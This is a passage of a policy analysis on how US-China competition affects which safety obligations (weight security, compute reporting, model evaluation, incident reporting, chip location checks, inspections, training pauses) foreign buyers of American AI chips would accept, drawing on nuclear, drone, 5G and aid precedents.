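Nuclear suppliers, unlike chip suppliers, also have an agreement that includes the rivals. The United States, the Soviet Union and five other countries began meeting in the mid-1970s, after India tested a nuclear device, and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, including China. Since 2011 its guidelines have asked members to export enrichment technology only to countries with the Additional Protocol or a comparable regional arrangement. The guidelines are not binding, but the Arms Control Association notes that neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, despite their nuclear cooperation with the kingdom.

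*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues that agreement among suppliers has a large effect on how fast nuclear weapons spread. Buyers can play competing suppliers off against one another to get technology on easier terms, but fewer countries can get what they need when suppliers form a cartel. A cartel is easiest to maintain when one power dominates and hardest when several great powers are competing intensely.

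Gheorghe's later book *Market of Doom* describes a nuclear market that was competitive from 1945 to 1974, regulated from 1975 to 1990 and tightly controlled from 1991 to 2014. China, India and Israel got what they needed for nuclear weapons during the first period. Brazil and Iraq started later and faced suppliers who were acting together.

These countries differed in other ways too. Israel and India had strong security reasons to persist, and war and inspections helped stop Iraq. Gheorghe also explains the spread of weapons, which is only indirect evidence about the terms of civilian sales. But the second period shows that rivals can agree on conditions even during a cold war. Washington and Moscow both wanted fewer nuclear states, and neither had to give up an advantage over the other to achieve that.

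China will never join an agreement to keep advanced chips out of China, so the United States and China cannot adopt the security conditions in current AI chip deals as common terms. China could conceivably agree that anyone who trains a very large model should report serious accidents, because an accident abroad could harm China too.

Such an agreement would change which conditions small buyers accept. In the earlier example, the American package for a small cluster was worth 10 to a ministry and the Chinese one 8. If only Washington adds a safety obligation with a burden of 3, its package falls to 7 and the ministry buys from Huawei. If both suppliers add the same obligation, the packages are worth 7 and 5, and the ministry accepts the American package with the obligation. The Chinese offer would then no longer keep Washington from imposing that obligation, however many chips Huawei could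 export.

### Armed drones

For years Washington treated large armed drones almost like missiles. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary 1987 agreement, are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, as the American Reaper can. Washington sold armed Reapers to Britain but turned down most other countries. In 2013 it let the UAE order an older model, the Predator, but only unarmed.

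China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime. During the 2010s the UAE and Saudi Arabia both bought armed Chinese drones, mainly from the Wing Loong and CH-4 families. The Wing Loong II has an advertised payload of 480 kilograms, just under the regime's 500-kilogram threshold. These drones cost a fraction of what an American Reaper does, and China asked few questions about their use. UN investigators later linked Wing Loongs operated by the UAE to air strikes in Libya, which American terms might have prohibited.

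The Chinese drones were good enough, though some buyers regretted them. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale in 2019, only a few years after it got them. That year, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s was fully ready for missions. Turkey had also begun to export armed drones, so dissatisfied buyers did not have to return to the United States.

Washington loosened its policy in stages. In 2015 it set terms under which it might sell armed drones to more countries, including a promise from buyers to use them in line with international law. In 2018 it made it easier for manufacturers to sell drones directly. In July 2020 it stopped applying the regime's strictest rule to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, such as the Reaper. That November it proposed selling the UAE up to 18 Reapers of a newer model, in the same package as the F-35s.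 In 2025 it began to review sales of large drones more like sales of fighter jets than of missiles.

American officials openly cited Chinese sales as a reason for the change. The drone manufacturers had also lobbied for it, and President Trump wanted more arms exports anyway, so competition from China was probably not the only cause. But that competition came first, and it undercut the main argument for refusing to sell, since the Gulf states already had armed drones.

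The near-ban on exporting American drones collapsed, but buyers still have to accept monitoring of how they store and use them. The case therefore supports critics of strict chip caps, such as Sacks, more than it supports critics of reporting duties.

A few dozen drones were enough for a Gulf air force, and China could easily build that many. The air force could also fly Chinese drones alongside American jets, as long as it kept the systems apart. A ministry that wants a small AI cluster is in much the same position because it needs few chips, can accept older ones and can keep its other computing on Nvidia. But China cannot fill an order for a large data center campus.

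### Huawei and 5G networks

In telecoms, the United States asked other governments to side against China by refusing Huawei's 5G equipment, but it had no full American replacement to offer. The main alternatives for 5G radio equipment were Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. From 2018, American officials warned allies that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment for spying or sabotage, and suggested that the United States might share less intelligence with countries that installed it.

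The American campaign against Huawei had limited success at first. In February 2020 Huawei said it had 91 commercial 5G contracts, more than half of them in Europe. Its equipment was at least as good as its competitors' and often cheaper, and Chinese state banks could help customers pay for it. Many operators were also tied to their existing suppliers, because early 5G networks worked through the operator's 4G equipment and the two generally had to come from the same company. An operator that had bought 4G from Huawei and wanted 5G from Ericsson would have had to replace much of its old network.

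American restrictions on Huawei's chip supply eventually changed some governments' minds, including Britain's. In January 2020 Britain decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of its networks but, despite strong American objections, to let it supply up to 35% of the rest. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that they could no longer be confident in the equipment Huawei would have to build without those chips. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It expected its restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

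American warnings did not persuade Britain to exclude Huawei, but damage to the company's supply led Britain to do so within months. Many countries in the Gulf, Africa and Southeast Asia kept buying from Huawei because they were less worried about Chinese spying or more concerned about cost.

The 5G market was in most ways the opposite of the AI chip market. In 2019 Huawei had plenty of excellent equipment to sell and was often the operator's existing supplier. In AI chips the existing supplier is usually Nvidia, and American controls already restrict the memory and factories that Huawei depends on. But telecom operators could mix suppliers by region, as chip buyers can by project. The equipment makers followed common technical standards but never agreed on security terms. Governments tried to coordinate as buyers instead, but a 2019 conference in Prague produced only non-binding principles.

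### Which market AI chips resemble

The comparison depends on the size of the order:

| Market | Rival's spare supply | Rival's quality | Could buyers mix? | Common terms among suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African aid in the 1990s | Little | – | Yes | Among Western donors |
| African aid since 2000 | Substantial | Equal | Yes | Not with China |
| Nuclear power | Large | Equal | With difficulty | Yes, including Russia and China |
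| Armed drones | Large | Lower but adequate | Yes | Not with China |
| 5G networks | Large until 2020 | Equal or better | Yes | No |
| AI chips, large campus | Very little | Lower | Partly | Not with China |
| AI chips, small cluster | Enough for a few buyers | Adequate for inference | Yes | Not with China |

AI chips for large data-center campuses most resemble African aid in the 1990s, because one group of countries controls nearly all the supply and the rival cannot replace it. That precedent is only mildly encouraging for anyone who wants safety conditions. Dunning describes the effect of aid on democracy as small even then, and the World Bank often paid borrowers that had not kept their promises.

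The market for small clusters already looks more like the drone market of the early 2010s, except that Chinese chips are slow and rather expensive, while Chinese drones were cheap. If Chinese production grew enough to serve larger buyers, more of the AI chip market would resemble the drone market. For this to happen, Huawei's chips would only have to be available in quantity and good enough for the buyer's purpose, even if they were worse than Nvidia's, and China would have to stay outside any agreement on terms. The comparison with 5G would fit only if China also caught up in quality, which is much further off.

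The United States relaxed its refusals to sell drones before it relaxed the duties that came with a purchase, and the shift took several years. Washington might therefore have time to notice Chinese chip exports growing and adjust its terms. But the Saudi nuclear agreement is a reason to doubt it would wait that long, because Washington conceded more in that deal than any rival is known to have offered.

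## Which safety obligations would be costly enough to lose a buyer

Buyers of American drones accept monitoring even though they could buy Chinese ones instead. Whether a buyer of AI chips would accept a safety obligation depends on what it requires. Meeting the obligation may cost money or take time, but it may also expose secrets or reduce the buyer country's control over its own affairs.

Two recent papers help to estimate how burdensome these obligations would be, though both are mainly about enforcing export controls and treaties. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten checks on exported chips that could be running within about a year, and rates how much access each one needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses how close 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware are to working. The ratings in both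 papers are expert judgements, not test results.

### Guarding model weights

To guard model weights, a data centre has to encrypt the files, limit who can enter the server rooms or log in to the machines, and check the backgrounds of its staff. This is mainly a security condition, but it also helps safety because a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards. The operator has to pay for guards and software, and the controls slow its engineers' work. The staff checks could cause offence if American officials decided which nationalities may work there.

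The partner has good reasons to meet most of these security requirements anyway, because American developers are unlikely to put their best models in a data centre that might leak them. The requirements are pointless for open-weight models, which anyone can copy legally.

### Screening cloud customers

The operator asks each customer for its legal name, owners, senior managers and intended use of the computing power, then checks the names against American lists of restricted parties. Avellar and Grunewald rate such checks as established and not invasive, and commercial software can automate much of the process. Checks designed for safety would examine the intended use more closely and might, for example, question a biology laboratory that used an unusual amount of computing power.

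The main cost is lost business, because some customers will prefer a cloud company that asks less of them. Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one company can spread its work over several others. Companies could catch this only by sharing customer information, which many would resist. The partner gains some protection against crime, but some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need much computing power.

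### Reporting large training runs

An operator can estimate the size of a training run from records that it already keeps for billing:

operations = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of use × number of chips

Ten thousand H100s running for 60 days at 40% of their peak speed perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a systemic risk, so this run would exceed the EU's threshold but not one of 10<sup>26</sup>.

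Ansari considers this kind of reporting ready to use. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report each customer's total computing use twice a year, and they rate the necessary audits as relatively invasive. Washington could use the totals to judge how much effort a company or ministry was putting into a new model. A twice-yearly report could also arrive after a three-month training run had finished and the developer had released the model. Reporting before the run would solve that problem but reveal the developer's plans.

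A determined developer could stay below the threshold by splitting a training run among several providers. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could disguise the training of BLOOM, a 2022 large language model, as 58 separate jobs.

### Evaluating powerful models before use

Under this obligation, a developer or a government institute would test a model for dangerous abilities before anyone relied on it. The computing is cheap; ten attempts at the British hacking test described earlier would cost about $850 with Claude Opus 4.6. Skilled testers cost much more, but still very little compared with a frontier cluster.

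Testing delays the new model, but the operator can keep using the chips to run the old one. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because testers have to question the model with its safeguards off, and a defence ministry may not want foreigners to know what its model can do. Ansari describes secure hardware that might eventually let a developer prove that it had run a particular test and got a particular result, without revealing the weights. The hardware still needs research before regulators could rely on it.

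Much depends on who decides whether a model can be used. If the partner's own institute runs agreed tests and shares the results, the partner keeps control and learns whether the model is safe. An American veto would be much harder to accept, as the F-35 talks suggest. Many partner states will only use models that someone else has already tested, so they might just have to check a certificate.

### Reporting serious incidents

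An operator would have to tell a named authority if, for example, a model escaped its controls or helped a customer attack a power grid. Reporting takes little work, and the AI Act already requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents.

After the June 2026 cut-off, a partner would worry most about how Washington would react to a report. The agreement could promise that an honest report would not by itself stop chip deliveries. If reporting went both ways, an American warning could also help the partner avoid an accident that had already happened elsewhere.

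### Confirming where chips are

The cheapest way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, and the chip answers using a secret key built into it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Abu Dhabi would rule out China but not Iran, so the system needs servers in several places.

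A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Unusually fast cables might still defeat a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds, and a smuggler might take over one of the servers. The method also cannot locate chips that are still in a warehouse.

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari, relying on the same earlier study, estimates less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years. Even the highest figure is about $2 for each AI chip Nvidia will make in 2026. Nvidia is already building a version of the system.

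Congress may soon make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, would require a security mechanism for exported AI chips within a year of becoming law. Inspections or company statements could meet the requirement instead of timed signals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that an industry association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

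On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills, probably including this one, to the annual defence act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If the bill becomes law, every foreign buyer of American AI chips will face a check of this kind, and no partner will be able to negotiate its removal.

Location checks are a security condition, and by themselves they reveal little more than where a chip is. Buyers may be more afraid of "region locking", in which a chip stops working if it cannot confirm its location. Ansari expects many states to find this kind of remote control unacceptable. A partner might therefore accept location checks only with a guarantee that Washington could not use them to switch off the partner's chips.

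### Admitting inspectors

Inspectors compare the serial numbers in a data centre with export records. They also have to test the machines, because a dishonest operator can replace them with fakes that carry the same numbers. Avellar and Grunewald describe an American indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly smuggled servers to China and set out replicas with copied labels for inspectors to find.

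Surprise visits are the hardest to cheat and probably the most unwelcome. Avellar and Grunewald rate only one of their ten checks, on-site inspection, as fully invasive. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, which an operator might be able to prepare for. She has no legal training, but the same concern led to short-notice inspections in nuclear safeguards.

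A commercial operator would lose some staff time. An army or police force would have to let foreigners near its most sensitive machines. Some alternatives are easier to accept:

- **Private auditors.** An accredited firm could do the work instead of American officials, though no accreditation system exists yet.
- **Live video.** Staff would carry a camera through the building while a remote auditor told them where to go.
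- **Random returns.** The operator would have a day or two to send particular chips to the nearest American embassy. If it had secretly sold a tenth of its chips, a random request for 30 would include at least one missing chip 96% of the time.

These alternatives are good at finding missing chips but would reveal little about how anyone uses the rest. A safety inspector would also want usage logs, test results and staff interviews, so inspections would be more intrusive than the ratings suggest.

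### Limiting or pausing training

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above an agreed size. Governments would track chips and license their use, and the chips might enforce a limit on the number of operations.

A pause could be expensive. At $40,000 each, 35,000 GB300s cost $1.4 billion. If they last three to five years, leaving them all idle for three months wastes $70 million to $117 million of that. The operator could avoid much of the loss by using the chips for inference.

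The loss of control matters more. In one design Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, so whoever issues the licences could cripple a national data centre. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A pause would therefore have to rely mainly on laws, reports and inspections until the early 2030s.

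Washington could hardly ask a partner to stop training models while American developers continued, because the partner would suspect Washington of trying to keep it behind. A partner benefits from a pause only if the leading developers stop too.

### A ranking of the obligations

The following ranking is a judgement, based on the costs above and on what partners have accepted so far. It runs from the obligation least likely to lose a buyer to the one most likely:

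| Obligation | Main cost to the partner | Do American security terms already cover it? | Partner's own benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Guarding model weights | Staff checks and slower work | Largely | Attracts AI developers |
| 2. Screening cloud customers | Some lost customers | Largely | Less crime |
| 3. Confirming where chips are | Fear of remote control | Increasingly | Perhaps faster licences |
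| 4. Reporting large training runs | Commercial secrecy | Partly, through usage records | Little |
| 5. Reporting serious incidents | Embarrassment and fear of a cut-off | No | Warnings from others |
| 6. Evaluating powerful models | Secrecy and some delay | No | Safer models |
| 7. Admitting inspectors | Secrecy and sovereignty | Partly | Little |
| 8. Limiting or pausing training | Control over national AI plans | No | Only if others stop too |

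A state that wants a large campus would probably accept obligations as demanding as model evaluations, argue about inspectors and refuse an open-ended pause. It might prefer a smaller campus to one that a foreign government could stop. A ministry buying a small cluster would hardly care about limits on training, since its cluster could never reach them. But inspectors or an American veto over its models could easily lead it to buy from Huawei instead.

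Most of the duties in the upper half of the table would add little work. Data centres that the Commerce Department has approved as validated end users already keep inventories of their chips and report every six months. They could add the size of each customer's largest training run to the same report. G42's planned Assurance Compute Framework would produce more detailed records. Incident reports and model evaluations need new procedures and different experts, so a buyer's acceptance of security audits is weaker evidence that it would accept these duties.

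Checking compliance may be harder for Washington than for its partners. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the export control bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would leave the bureau short of resources. They therefore favour checks that companies and private auditors can carry out.

### The conditions in Chinese offers

Huawei's known offers contain no safety obligations, but a buyer that turns to China to avoid American ones may have to accept political and financial conditions, which are common in Chinese loans. *How China Lends* (Gelpern et al., 2021) examined 100 contracts between Chinese state-owned lenders and foreign governments. Many required the borrower to keep the terms secret. The China Development Bank's contracts treated a break in diplomatic relations with Beijing as a default, so a borrower that recognised Taiwan could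 have to repay early.

China also has the legal means to impose security conditions. Its Export Control Law of 2020 requires foreign users of controlled goods to promise not to resell them or change their use without permission. AI chips are not known to be among those goods, but Beijing could add them. Buyers who rent computing power in China also face the data risks described earlier.

In the earlier small-cluster example, the ministry would accept American conditions with a burden of up to 2. If the Chinese offer also carries conditions with a burden of 3, which the example left out, that limit rises to 5. American negotiators could therefore ask for somewhat heavier obligations if they help buyers compare the full terms of both offers. This won't work with a government that trusts Beijing more than Washington.

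Beijing also supports some safety measures. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for testing based on a system's level of risk and for keeping AI under human control. It also opposed using technological monopolies to hold back other countries. China might therefore support a common duty to test models while opposing an American scheme that withholds chips from states that refuse.

### Improving the American offer

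Washington could compensate buyers for safety obligations with faster delivery, cheaper finance or better access to models. Faster delivery is particularly valuable for large orders. If a full set of duties requires 20 staff at $200,000 a year each, it costs $4 million a year. With computing prices falling by 30% a year, as assumed earlier, getting chips a month sooner is worth about 3% of what they earn. For a $1.4 billion order that earns back only its cost, that is about $41 million, enough to pay the staff for ten years.

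The same incentive is worth little to a small buyer. An order with the computing power of 1,000 H100s would be about 400 GB300s and cost $16 million. Getting those chips a month earlier would be worth less than $500,000, enough to pay the same staff for about six weeks. Washington would do better to exempt small buyers from most of the paperwork, or let an American cloud company do it for them. A country short of dollars, such as Egypt, might value a loan more than earlier delivery.

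Incentives would probably work best if linked to particular duties. A partner that reported incidents could receive confidential warnings about flaws found elsewhere, and one that evaluated models could get early access to American models for cyber defence. Washington could also promise notice before withdrawing ordinary services. It could withhold some of these benefits if the partner stopped complying.

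Such offers also have a downside for the United States, because delivering a partner's chips sooner while production is short may delay deliveries to an American company.

### Common terms with China

The United States and China could also agree on common terms for their exports, as nuclear suppliers did, so that buyers could not escape an obligation by switching suppliers. The best candidates would be requirements to report incidents, test models and disclose large training runs. Huawei would lose almost no sales over the disclosure requirement, since few of its foreign customers could train a frontier model. For the same reason, that requirement would do little to improve safety in the small deals where Huawei competes.

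Beijing might still ask for something in return, such as the looser controls on high-bandwidth memory that it sought in 2025. If it got them, Huawei could compete for larger orders.

An agreement between the United States and China on export terms would be easier to check than one on what each country does at home. A buyer with offers from both could compare them, although the secrecy clauses common in Chinese loans might prevent it from showing the Chinese offer to Washington. If the two countries wanted the chips to enforce rules, each would worry about hidden flaws in the other's design. *Part III* of a series on secure AI hardware (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that each side could supply its own security processor for every chip, and that the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed.

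The talks between Trump and Xi have not come close to such terms. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments still agreed to a dialogue, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue is about the technology's risks and benefits, and there is a separate channel for AI incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

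Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a weak source, says the leaders also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but does not say what they would be. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

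The American and Chinese governments have announced nothing about what chip suppliers should require of their customers. An understanding about military decisions would not make Huawei ask Egypt to test a model or report an accident. The incident channel is the most useful starting point, because the two countries could agree on what counts as a serious incident and then ask their customers to report the same kinds of incident. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and still had to settle tariff cuts and their trade truce.
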